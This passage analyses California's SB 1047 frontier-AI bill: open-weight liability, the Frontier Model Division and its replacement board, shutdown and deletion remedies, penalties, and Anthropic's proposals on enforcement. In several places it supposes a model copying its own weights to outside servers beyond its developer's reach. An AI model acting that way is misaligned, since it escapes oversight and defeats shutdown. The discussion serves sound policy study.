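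Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face compared requiring assurances about derivative models to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is unfair in one way, since the bill dealt only with mass casualties and similarly grave harm. The three organizations had a stronger case when they objected to making developers name in advance the tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. The August amendments partly addressed their objections by dropping that requirement and replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but developers still had to assess what other people's modifications might do.

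The $10 million threshold mainly protected people who fine-tuned a model. The original developer remained responsible for what those people made unless they did enough fine-tuning to create a new covered model, which would cost at least $30 million at 10^18 operations per dollar. Each company had to reach the threshold by itself; earlier fine-tuning by others did not count.

The committee had doubted in June whether a developer could vouch for its model across so wide a range of modifications. Its analysis cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It compared this with OpenAI's statement to customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data, while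 the bill kept the original developer responsible for modifications that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power.

Read literally, the drafting mistake about cheap fine-tuning would have relieved the original developer of some of this responsibility, but relying on it as a defence would have been risky. The bill required developers to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which explicitly included fine-tuning, and the attorney general could have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

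The final bill gave developers more protection by excluding harm that their creation, storage, use or release of a model had neither caused nor "materially enabled." In Calvin's example, a malicious person turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The developer would not be liable if that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway.

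That test favours a developer whose model resembles others already in circulation. It offers less protection to the first company to release the weights of a much more capable model, because an attacker might have had no substitute. The prediction about open models "near today's frontier" was therefore right about which models were most exposed, even if "phasing out" was too strong. The company would still have had a defence if it had taken reasonable care, but it would have had to take nearly all of that care before release, because it could not later add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model, as the developer of a hosted model can.

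At the June hearing, Wiener replied that people could already sue a developer under ordinary negligence law if someone misused its model, and that liability under SB 1047 was "dramatically narrower" because only the attorney general could sue, and only over extreme harm. He was right that open developers already faced legal risk, but the bill would have added to it, as he confirmed when Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits. Wiener also told the committee that a developer who had done the safety evaluation was protected. The bill's text was stricter, barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however thoroughly they had tested it.

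Some critics were still unconvinced after the August amendments. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes a critic who thought it could slow or even stop the release of open models. The strength of the deterrent would have depended on what the tests found. If a model showed no dangerous abilities, even after fine-tuning, its developer would have faced the cost of testing and some uncertainty about how much care a court would demand. If removing the safeguards made the model dangerous, the developer would have had a strong reason to keep the weights private, as the bill's supporters wanted.

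Lofgren doubted that the danger justified even this much. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

### Copies beyond the switch

Some supporters of the bill had the opposite complaint. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the June clarification as a statement of what the bill had always meant, but he did not think it made anyone safer. He wrote that an open-weight model is impossible to shut down, so exempting it "actually undermines the safety purpose". He made the same criticism of the rule that a developer had to report incidents only for models under its control.

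The criticism is hard to answer where it concerns the switch. A full shutdown would have worked against a training run that went wrong, a hosted model that criminals were misusing, or a product that had begun to behave dangerously. It would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from running stolen weights, or a model that had copied itself to outside servers. Supporters had cited self-copying as a danger when they argued for the bill.

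Wiener presented the limit as a deliberate compromise. He wrote to Lofgren that the provision balanced safety with "the need to support open-source development", and in his open letter he called it friendlier to open-source developers than to closed ones. For dangerous open models, he relied on the requirement that developers test for hazardous capabilities before release and install reasonable safeguards if they found any. These duties address part of Mowshowitz's complaint, but they depend on the tests finding the danger in time and on the safeguards still working when other people can change the weights. Wiener did not discuss stolen copies in either letter.

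No wording of the bill could have enabled developers to shut down copies on other people's machines. Legislators would have had to ban the release of weights to keep every copy within developers' reach, and even a ban would not have helped if the weights were stolen. A cluster operator's ability to shut down its machines might have stopped a thief who rented a very large cluster. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a thief could usually have stayed below the threshold for the operator's duty.

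## The Frontier Model Division and the board that replaced it

SB 1047 would have sent the state a steady flow of documents, from safety and security protocols to reports of stolen weights, and somebody had to read them. Until August 2024, the drafts gave this job to the Frontier Model Division. The California Legislature's 8 April text placed it in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own computer projects. Its main duties were to:

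- review the certificates of compliance that developers sent in each year, and publish a summary of its findings;
- advise the attorney general on possible violations;
- issue guidance, standards and best practices for preventing unreasonable risks;
- publish developers' incident reports in anonymous form;
- charge fees to cover its costs.

The division's smaller duties would have included drafting model jury instructions, running confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices without breaking competition law, appointing a committee on open-source AI, advising legislators, and monitoring the market for AI models. In May the Senate Appropriations Committee adopted amendments that cut several of the division's responsibilities. By the bill's 3 July draft, the meetings, the advice to legislators and the market monitoring were gone, but the five main duties remained.

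### Powers the division lacked

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". A licensing body decides in advance who may sell something, as drug regulators do with new medicines. Under the July draft, a developer could release a covered model and send the division its certificate up to 30 days later, and the division had no power to reject the certificate.

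The committee's amendments came closer to licensing than its statement suggests. Under the 20 June draft, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a private auditor before using a covered model or offering it to the public, and the division would have decided which auditors could issue one. An auditor could have kept a model off the market by refusing to certify it. Thirteen days later, the July amendments replaced this rule with a yearly audit and dropped the accreditation of auditors.

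The division could not order a company to stop, either. It would have had to persuade somebody else to act, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX airliner by its own order in March 2019. If a developer had learned on a Monday that its model had been copying its own weights to outside servers, the July draft would have required it to tell the division by Thursday. The division could then have advised the attorney general that the company had broken the law, the attorney general could have sued, and a court could have ordered a shutdown.

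The division's strongest tool was its guidance. The 8 April draft required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included any applicable guidance the division issued. If the division had required developers to suspend training after a certain test result, a company that continued would have broken the law. Such a general rule could have had much the same effect as an order to a particular company. By July, developers only had to "consider" the guidance.

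### Advice on emergencies

The division's closest connection to halting AI was its role in advising on the governor's emergency powers. Both the April and July drafts required it to issue guidance on which kinds of AI incident were likely to amount to a state of emergency, and on what the governor could order after proclaiming one. They also required it to appoint a committee to advise the governor on when a proclamation might be necessary and how to respond.

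California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency during a disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property". Section 8558 of the Government Code lists causes including fire, storm, riot and cyberterrorism, according to a Senate committee's summary in the CalMatters collection. After a proclamation, the governor can direct every state agency, use the state's general power to protect public health and safety, and take over private property in return for payment. Newsom's stay-at-home order of March 2020, issued under the Act during the covid-19 pandemic, closed businesses across the state.

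The governor therefore probably already had the power to halt AI models, though nobody had tried to use it. The division's guidance would not have added to the governor's authority, and the drafts said that it could not restrict that authority, but it could have saved time. An AI-driven cyberattack that blacked out Los Angeles would plainly have qualified as an emergency. A model that had only copied itself to outside servers is a harder case, because it is unclear whether anyone is in extreme peril yet. Without the guidance, a governor facing that question for the first time might have spent days getting legal advice.

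Guidance written in advance could have listed possible orders, such as telling a developer to carry out a full shutdown or a cloud company to cut off a customer. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would have made such orders more useful, since a company with no quick way to stop its model cannot promptly obey a shutdown order.

The guidance might also have settled what counted as an emergency for cluster operators, which the early drafts left undefined.

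The drafts set no deadline for the first emergency guidance and no qualifications for the committee's members, and the governor could have ignored both the guidance and the committee. A developer could have challenged an emergency order in court, perhaps by arguing that a California proclamation did not extend to data centres in other states.

### The June amendments

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expanded the division's powers and then put it under closer supervision. The division would have accredited the auditors whose certificates developers needed and, from 2027, reset the number of training operations that defined a covered model. The committee noted that the division could then decide which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it.

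The committee therefore created the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the division, and moved the division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent body, the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed three of the board's five members, one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen one each. The committee that created the board hoped this mix would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias".

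The committee wanted the division to be able to raise or lower the threshold. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly 10^25 operations, and the committee thought a future model trained with that many might be dangerous. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also prove harmless, and a fixed threshold could then overwhelm the division with paperwork about them.

In practice, the division could have exempted models more easily than it could have added them, because it had no power over the separate $100 million cost threshold. Lowering the operation threshold would have brought new models under the bill only if computing cost more than a dollar per 10^18 operations.

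The threshold for fine-tuning, by contrast, had no minimum cost until August. The division could have lowered it so far that small companies adapting a covered model would have counted as developers, with all the bill's duties. The $10 million minimum added that month prevented this.

### What the division would have cost

The Department of Technology estimated that the bill would cost it more than $7 million in setup and more than $9 million a year after that, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis for its May hearing. The department expected to need 24 permanent staff, two temporary project managers, and outside consultants. These figures cover the division and early work on CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, so the division alone would have cost less.

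The bill would have let the division charge developers fees up to the reasonable cost of its work, excluding CalCompute. The fees would have gone into a dedicated fund that the division could spend only with the legislature's approval. If five companies had shared the full $9 million, each would have paid $1.8 million a year, less than 2 percent of the minimum computing cost of a single covered model. But the state might have had to pay for the first years, since the division would have needed staff before many, or possibly any, covered models existed.

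A later proposal suggests the estimate was modest. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on budgets, assessed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies. The office put the likely cost at tens of millions of dollars a year.

### The division's removal in August

Business groups had objected to the division from the start. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, complained in April that the new regulator's mandate was unclear and ambitious, and argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff warned that the session's many AI bills would duplicate work and could lead to inconsistent recommendations. In a July letter mainly about the attorney general's lawsuits, Anthropic also asked legislators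 to remove the division.

The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. Calvin attributes the change to concerns about "excessive institutional overhead". He writes that the division's three most important responsibilities went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing body that oversees many of the state's administrative departments. The table shows what happened to these and other functions.

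| Function | 8 April draft | 3 July draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving developers' reports | Division | Division | Attorney general |
| Advising the attorney general on violations | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Publishing anonymous incident reports | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Issuing safety guidance | Division | Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Resetting the operation thresholds | Nobody | Division | Government Operations Agency |
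| Setting standards for auditors | Division, by accreditation | Division, by guidance | Government Operations Agency, by binding regulation |
| Advising on emergencies | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Charging fees | Division | Division | Nobody |

Under the final text, the agency would have written the regulations and guidance, including the thresholds, and the Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them before they took effect. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* instead describes the board as issuing guidance and setting thresholds itself. The board could have refused a proposal, but it would have had no power to investigate a company, bring a lawsuit or stop a model.

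The state's role grew in some respects. The July draft had called for a review of existing guidance every two years, while the final text required new guidance every year from 2027. The rules for auditors became binding, although the agency could issue them as late as January 2027, after the first audits were due in 2026. The thresholds now had to cover models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm, instead of those posing "the greatest risk".

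### A larger board

The August amendments also expanded the board from five members to nine. In the final text, as archived by AGORA, the governor appointed five of them, subject to Senate confirmation. One would have come from the open-source community and another from an AI company or elsewhere in the industry. The other three would have been specialists: one in AI safety, one in defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and one in weapons of mass destruction.

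The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the last two members, whose backgrounds the bill did not specify.

The July draft had no rules on conflicts of interest. The final text prohibited members from taking instructions from anyone or having a financial interest in an entity the board regulated. The industry member therefore could not have been an OpenAI employee with shares in the company, and would probably have come from a smaller firm or been retired. However, whoever appointed a member could dismiss that person at any time, so a governor could have replaced an appointee because of how they voted, despite the ban on instructions.

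### What the attorney general would have received

Statements of compliance, incident reports, and redacted protocols and audit reports would have gone to the attorney general instead of the division. Developers would also have had to publish the redacted protocols and audit reports. The public would therefore have learned more about each company's plans than under the July draft, when it would have seen only the division's summaries, but less about incidents, because nobody would have had to publish anonymous reports of them any more.

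Under the July draft, one of the division's smaller jobs was to write jury instructions on how to judge a developer's protocol and investigation of risks. The final bill instead listed similar considerations in its text, as the factors for judging reasonable care.

The emergency functions disappeared. The governor kept the same powers under the Emergency Services Act, but no office had to work out in advance when to use them against an AI model. The next year, SB 53 partly filled this gap by directing reports of serious AI incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature analysis.

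### Whether the attorney general needed a technical body

With the division gone, the attorney general's lawyers would have received most of the technical reports. The office has plenty of experience with complicated lawsuits, and it could have hired expert witnesses to explain a model's test results to a court, as it can for a drug trial or a bank's trading records. The yearly audit would also have given the office an outside assessment of each developer by auditors who had seen the unredacted documents.

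Expert witnesses are most useful once lawyers know they have a case. The division would have helped earlier, when an incident report arrived and someone had to recognize that an odd pattern in a server log was serious. Under the final text, the attorney general would have received incident reports within 72 hours but would have had no technical staff assigned to read them, and an audit might have been months away. Removing the division therefore weakened the bill's provisions for fast-moving incidents.

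A 2025 bill, SB 69, suggests that the attorney general's office did need more expertise. It proposed building up knowledge of AI in the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general leads. According to a California Legislature analysis, the department expected to need 28 staff, plus outside consultants, at a cost of $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that. SB 69 covered many uses of AI besides frontier models, so these figures do not directly measure what SB 1047 required. But they are close enough to the division's budget to suggest that removing the division would have moved much of the cost elsewhere or left the work undone. Because the August amendments also dropped the fees, taxpayers would have paid more of that cost.

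The division would not have had this expertise at first. The Department of Technology told legislators that it would need a special recruitment strategy and, in the short term, consultants. The division would have had to compete for staff with the companies it was supposed to oversee, and it could hardly have matched their salaries.

A slow start at the division would have done less damage than at a licensing agency, because developers would not have needed its approval to train or release a model. The danger was that the guidance would be out of date, or that nobody would read a report in time.

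Another worry about specialized regulators is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, raised this concern about CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster. Early drafts let the Department of Technology accept private donations for the cluster, and the institute warned that money from large technology companies could make future regulation "beholden to these interests". As of April, the bill would also have placed the Frontier Model Division in that department.

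The division issued no licences, so it had few ways to favour a company, but it could have written weak guidance or, from June, raised the threshold until the company's models fell outside the law. The Government Operations Agency inherited both powers, so removing the division did not remove the risk of favouritism. The new conflict-of-interest rules offered better protection, and legislators could have applied them to the board while keeping the division's technical staff.

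## What the attorney general could ask a court to order

Apart from the governor's emergency powers, the state's only way to halt a model under SB 1047 was for the attorney general to sue the developer and ask a judge for an order. Early drafts explicitly allowed judges to order a developer to shut down or delete a model. The final bill mentioned neither remedy but still allowed injunctions, with fewer conditions than in the July draft.

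| Draft | Did the attorney general have to sue? | Orders named in the text | Did an order require harm or imminent risk? | Did a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Yes | Deletion, full shutdown | Deletion did; full shutdown is unclear | No |
| 20 June | No | Deletion, full shutdown | Deletion did; full shutdown is unclear | No |
| 3 July | No | Modification, full shutdown, deletion | Yes | No |
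| Final | No | None | Not expressly | Yes, for most violations by developers |

The California Legislature's 8 April draft required the attorney general to sue anyone they had "reasonable cause to believe" was breaking the law. Taken strictly, this applied even to trivial violations, such as sending the regulator an updated safety protocol a day late. In practice the attorney general would have had some discretion, because they would have decided what counted as reasonable cause and courts rarely force a public lawyer to sue. The 20 June draft made that discretion explicit by changing "shall commence a civil action" to "may".

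The June draft also limited what a court could do about violations in the bill's first year, which would have begun in January 2025. A judge could not have imposed a civil penalty or ordered a model deleted, and could have ordered a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener had promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that he would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure the enforcement clause. The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July, and the draft printed the next day put every kind of order into one paragraph. It also added orders to "modify" a model, which might have meant restoring a safeguard or cutting off a dangerous tool. A judge could grant these orders only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This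 condition was far easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm. Damage to a single factory machine would have met it, although the attorney general would still have had to prove that the developer broke the law.

### Whether a shutdown order required harm

The April draft split the remedies between two paragraphs. The first covered "preventive relief", which included injunctions, restraining orders and the deletion of a model and its weights. A judge could grant relief under that paragraph only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The second paragraph, which also covered monetary damages, allowed an order for a full shutdown without that condition.

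The draft's literal wording let a judge shut down a model over any violation, even a missed yearly review of the developer's protocol. The Senate Judiciary Committee read it more narrowly. In its analysis, the committee listed injunctions, deletion, damages and full shutdown, and wrote that "these remedies are only available in response to harm" or imminent risk. Later in the analysis, however, it applied that condition only to relief "ranging from a temporary injunction to deletion" and did not mention full shutdown.

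The Assembly privacy committee repeated the broader statement almost word for word in June, along with the April formula for penalties, which does not match the 20 June draft. The committee probably copied the whole passage, so its agreement adds little support for the broader statement.

California judges can consult committee analyses when a law is ambiguous, and there was a reasonable case for the Senate committee's reading. A shutdown order is a kind of injunction, so it arguably already counted as preventive relief. It would also be strange to require danger for an order restraining one use of a model but not for an order shutting down the whole model.

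The special limits for violations before 2026 suggest the opposite. They prohibited the full shutdown of a model that did not present an imminent threat. If every shutdown order already required harm or imminent risk, that rule would have mattered only for a model that had done harm but no longer threatened any. The literal reading therefore seems better, at least for the June draft, though few judges would have ordered a shutdown without evidence of danger. The July draft removed the doubt by applying one condition to all the orders.

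### What a judge could have ordered under the final text

In the final text, as archived by AGORA, the attorney general could obtain "injunctive or declaratory relief" and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires, without an order to do anything. This part of the clause no longer included the harm condition.

Calvin writes that the change simplified the bill and brought it closer to existing California law. Under that law, he writes, courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable when truly necessary." He also notes that the bill no longer explicitly mentioned full shutdown or deletion.

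His summary fits lawsuits between private parties better than lawsuits by the state. The California Supreme Court set a more lenient test for governments in IT Corp. v. County of Imperial (1983), in which a county had tried to make a waste company obey its permit. The test applies when a government asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case is pending, under a law that expressly provides for injunctions. If the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms on each side.

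SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions, so this test would probably have applied. An order to publish a missing document would do a developer little harm, so the presumption would usually have decided the question in the attorney general's favor. An order to shut down a product with millions of users would cause grave harm, so the attorney general would have needed evidence of a real danger. California law would therefore have partly restored the condition that legislators had removed, applying it more strictly to more severe orders.

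An injunction also has to fit the violation. If a developer had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a court would most naturally have ordered the developer to stop offering and using it until the risk was reduced. That order would in effect have shut down one model, whereas the bill's definition of a full shutdown could be read to include every covered model the developer controlled. If the developer had merely been late in reporting an incident, a judge would have ordered it to report, and shutting down the model would have been disproportionate.

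The final bill still gave courts the power to halt a model, even though legislators had removed the words "full shutdown" from the clause. A developer could have objected that courts sometimes treat such a removal as a sign that the legislature rejected the idea. But the bill prohibited the release of dangerous models, and courts could hardly have enforced that ban without the power to order a developer to withdraw one.

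The objection is stronger for deletion, which a judge cannot reverse. Shutting a model down removes most of the danger, and storing its weights securely removes much of the rest. The precedents for deletion involve different circumstances. In 2021, for example, the photo-storage company Everalbum settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Everalbum had no right to use those photos to build the models. Under SB 1047, a judge might have considered deletion for a developer that repeatedly failed to keep a dangerous model secure, but probably not for much else.

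A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so if the danger is urgent, while a preliminary injunction usually takes weeks or months. In May 2020 California's attorney general and three cities sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as independent contractors. In August, before any trial, a judge ordered the companies to stop this practice, which was central to their business. An appeals court suspended the order ten days later and upheld it in October, less than two weeks before voters approved a ballot measure exempting the companies. The appeal therefore prevented much of the order's effect.

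In California, an appeal automatically suspends a court order that requires a company to do something new, but usually not one that tells it to stop doing something. A developer could therefore have delayed an order to build a shutdown capability by appealing, while an order to stop training a model would more likely have stayed in force during the appeal.

The bill also limited which copies an order could stop. The developer's duties did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with a contract with a federal agency. If a contract guaranteed the Department of Defense uninterrupted use of a model, the attorney general might have been unable to halt the copy serving the department.

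Wiener told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). A court with authority over a company can order it to act in other states. But a developer would surely have argued that one state should not shut down a service nationwide, and a cautious judge might have limited the order to users in California. That narrower order would have done little to stop someone in Texas from using the model to attack a California power station.

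### The penalties

A court could also impose civil penalties. In April the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one. By 20 June legislators had replaced development cost with the cost of the computing power used to train the model, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. This was easier to check because it excluded data purchases and probably also the many experiments that come before a final training run.

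A developer that spent $100 million on computing for a model could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. If the computing had cost $1 billion, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. Fine-tuning that turned a model into a covered model might have cost only a little over $10 million, and if a court counted only that cost, the maximum penalty for a first violation could have been as low as about $1 million.

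The bill did not explain how to count violations, and it set no overall limit on penalties for developers. Suppose the attorney general proved in one lawsuit that a developer had failed to secure its model, test it and report a theft, and that all three failures contributed to the same harm. If the court counted them separately, the maximum penalty would have been 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 percent of the model's computing cost, or $70 million if that cost was $100 million. If the court treated them as a single violation, the maximum would have been $10 million.

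Penalties would have depended on the size of the training run, regardless of the damage caused. A model that cost $100 million to train and caused $500 million of damage could have brought a first penalty of only $10 million, or 2 percent of the damage. The total could have been much larger, because the attorney general could also have sought monetary damages, and punitive damages in cases of malice, fraud or oppression. The court would have had to hold related companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, for example by putting a risky model into a poorly funded subsidiary, and if this would have frustrated a penalty or an injunction.

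The August amendments set much lower limits on penalties for operators of computing clusters: $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. An operator would have reached the total only after 101 related violations. A $50,000 penalty would have mattered little to a cloud company with a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so an injunction would have been the more serious threat.

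The same limits applied to auditors, but some of the drafting was careless. The $50,000 limit referred only to the section on computing clusters, which left the maximum for an auditor's first violation unclear. The clause on dishonest auditors also cited the wrong paragraph, one about publishing audit reports. That mistake probably would not have protected them, because another part of the clause penalized any intentional violation of the auditing rules.

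### A missing switch and no accident

Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a covered model and never builds a way to shut it down. The model works well and nobody is hurt, but in 2026 an employee reports the omission to the attorney general. The developer has broken one of the bill's clearest duties, though drafts of the bill differed greatly on what the state could do about it.

Under the April text, the attorney general would have had to sue and could have sought a penalty. A judge could not have ordered the developer to build the missing shutdown capability, because that was preventive relief, which required harm or imminent risk. On a literal reading, though, the judge could have issued the harsher order of a full shutdown, which the developer would have had no quick way to obey. The June draft had the same flaw, but it let the attorney general decide whether to sue.

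If a developer's model lacked a shutdown switch but had done no harm and posed no imminent risk, the July draft allowed a penalty of up to $10 million but no injunction. The developer could have paid the penalty and continued operating the model without a switch, at least until the state sued again and sought up to $30 million.

The final text reversed this. A developer would have faced the large penalties only if its violation caused harm or was itself "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The attorney general might have argued that running a model without an off switch was such a threat, especially if tests had shown that the model could help someone build a weapon. The argument would almost certainly have failed for a model that showed no sign of danger. There would also have been no damages to recover, because nobody had lost anything.

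The attorney general could still have asked for an injunction. A judge would probably have given the developer a deadline to build the shutdown capability and barred it from training another covered model until then. An order to shut down the existing model would have been harder to justify unless the developer missed the deadline. Ignoring the order would have been contempt of court, and a California judge can jail the people responsible until they comply. The developer might also have had to pay the state's legal costs.

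The attorney general could probably also have sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, because SB 1047 did not limit other laws. The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue over business practices that break other laws, and seek an injunction and up to $2,500 for each violation without proving harm. One such penalty would be negligible for a company that can afford a $100 million training run, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each customer.

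Compared with the July draft, the final bill thus made it easier for the state to get a shutdown capability built, but harder to punish a developer for not having built it in time. A developer that expected to cause no harm could have skipped the work and built the capability only if someone noticed and a court ordered it, though the yearly audits would have made this riskier.

### The dispute over enforcement before harm

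Well before the August amendments, legislators had begun arguing about whether to act before anyone was hurt. At the July hearing, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the bill used hypothetical tests to regulate hypothetical risks. He wanted the state to fund research on testing first, and pointed out that governments did not regulate cars in 1900. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked whether legislators should "wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety". Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died before the United States regulated cars in the 1960s.

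Another member, Joe Patterson, liked the idea of testing but worried that the penalties were heavy-handed. Wiener answered that the attorney general's office did not have "the capacity to run around suing everyone." He compared the bill to housing law, saying the attorney general had filed almost no lawsuits under that law except in extreme cases. Ari Kagan, an AI consultant working with Wiener, called the bill "extremely light-touch enforcement" at a town hall, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

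Wiener also told Patterson that a developer could be sued only if it had failed to do what the bill required and catastrophic harm had followed. This was wrong, because neither the draft before the committee nor the one printed the next day required any harm for a penalty. Earlier in the hearing Wiener had described the clause more accurately, saying the attorney general could sue if a developer skipped its safety evaluation or violated the bill. His point about limited resources was fair, but it was a prediction about how future attorneys general would behave, and a company deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a model might not have wanted to rely on it.

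In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed case against enforcing the bill before harm occurred. The company, which develops the Claude models, said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all its proposed changes.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, with its chief executive closely involved, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. If the state enforced detailed standards this early, it might be wrong about what worked, and companies would waste effort on the wrong precautions. Anthropic accepted that such enforcement could make sense in a mature industry with established practices.

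The company proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol but could decide what to put in it. If a catastrophe occurred and a weakness in the protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Before any harm, the state could act only if:

- a developer failed to write, publish or carry out a protocol;
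- it made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Anthropic was willing to let the state step in during an emergency, and its letter did not ask legislators to remove the shutdown duty. But it objected to deletion, which could destroy a model that had taken enormous time and money to create. It suggested "Full Securing" instead, which meant deleting all copies of the weights except a minimal number in highly secure storage. This would have protected the public from theft almost as well as deletion, while keeping the model available for research or as evidence. It would also have let the developer bring the model back later, so a court would have had to continue its oversight.

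The argument from uncertainty was strong against the vaguest parts of the July draft. Developers had to choose tests that would give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and could face a penalty of $10 million or more for choosing badly, even if the model never hurt anyone. The argument was much weaker against the duty to build a shutdown capability, because companies already know how to switch off a service they host, and an inspector can check whether they are able to. Yet under Anthropic's plan, the state could not have enforced that duty before an emergency unless the developer's own protocol had promised to build one.

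Deterrence also works poorly when a company cannot pay for the damage it does. A startup that had spent all its investors' money on one training run might have gone bankrupt before it could compensate the victims of a large cyberattack, so its owners would have had less reason to be careful than those of a company with more to lose. Most of the harm from ignoring the risks would have fallen on other people, although Anthropic hoped its plan would appeal to people who doubted the risks because they could ignore them "at their own peril". The Assembly privacy committee had argued for acting earlier, quoting a warning from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harm would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late."

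### The August compromise

The amendments Wiener announced on 15 August partly met Anthropic's requests. Calvin attributes the new limit on penalties to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". The table shows what happened to the company's main requests on enforcement.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| No penalties before harm, with narrow exceptions | Largely adopted for developers |
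| No other enforcement before harm, with the same exceptions | Rejected; injunctions lost their harm condition |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Replace deletion with "Full Securing" | Neither remedy named |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Rejected; 72 hours kept |

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had wanted. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

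Anthropic gave the most credit to the rule that developers publish their protocols and be honest about them. It was still worried about the auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" and follow binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. It feared that if the agency wrote those rules badly, audits could miss the most important safety questions and bring back some of the enforcement before any harm had occurred that the amendments had cut.

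Anthropic also complained that the attorney general "retains broad authority" to enforce the whole bill through injunctions before any harm occurs. It considered this much narrower than the earlier enforcement powers, but still "a vector for overreach." Anthropic was right about the final text but wrong to suggest that the power was left over from earlier drafts. The July draft allowed injunctions only for a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August amendments removed the attorney general's power to seek large penalties before harm and added a broader power to seek injunctions.

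Trading penalties for injunctions was a good choice for halting dangerous models, because an injunction can stop a training run or take a product off the market before anyone is hurt, while a penalty punishes a developer after the fact. Injunctions also suit a young field better, since a company that has made an honest mistake about safety has to fix the problem but does not lose $10 million. However, the trade gave developers less incentive to comply before the state intervened.

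Anthropic thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously. It also suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had better established practices. Anthropic was more critical in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, and wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits the early drafts of SB 1047 better than the final one, which left the details of the safety protocols to the companies, as Anthropic had told Newsom.

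## The industry's arguments against the bill and the replies

Anthropic told legislators which changes would win its support, but most other industry critics wanted the bill to fail. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 registered opponents, nearly all of them trade associations. Some, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, represent technology companies, while others, such as the California Land Title Association, have no obvious connection with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote to legislators on behalf of a coalition of these groups.

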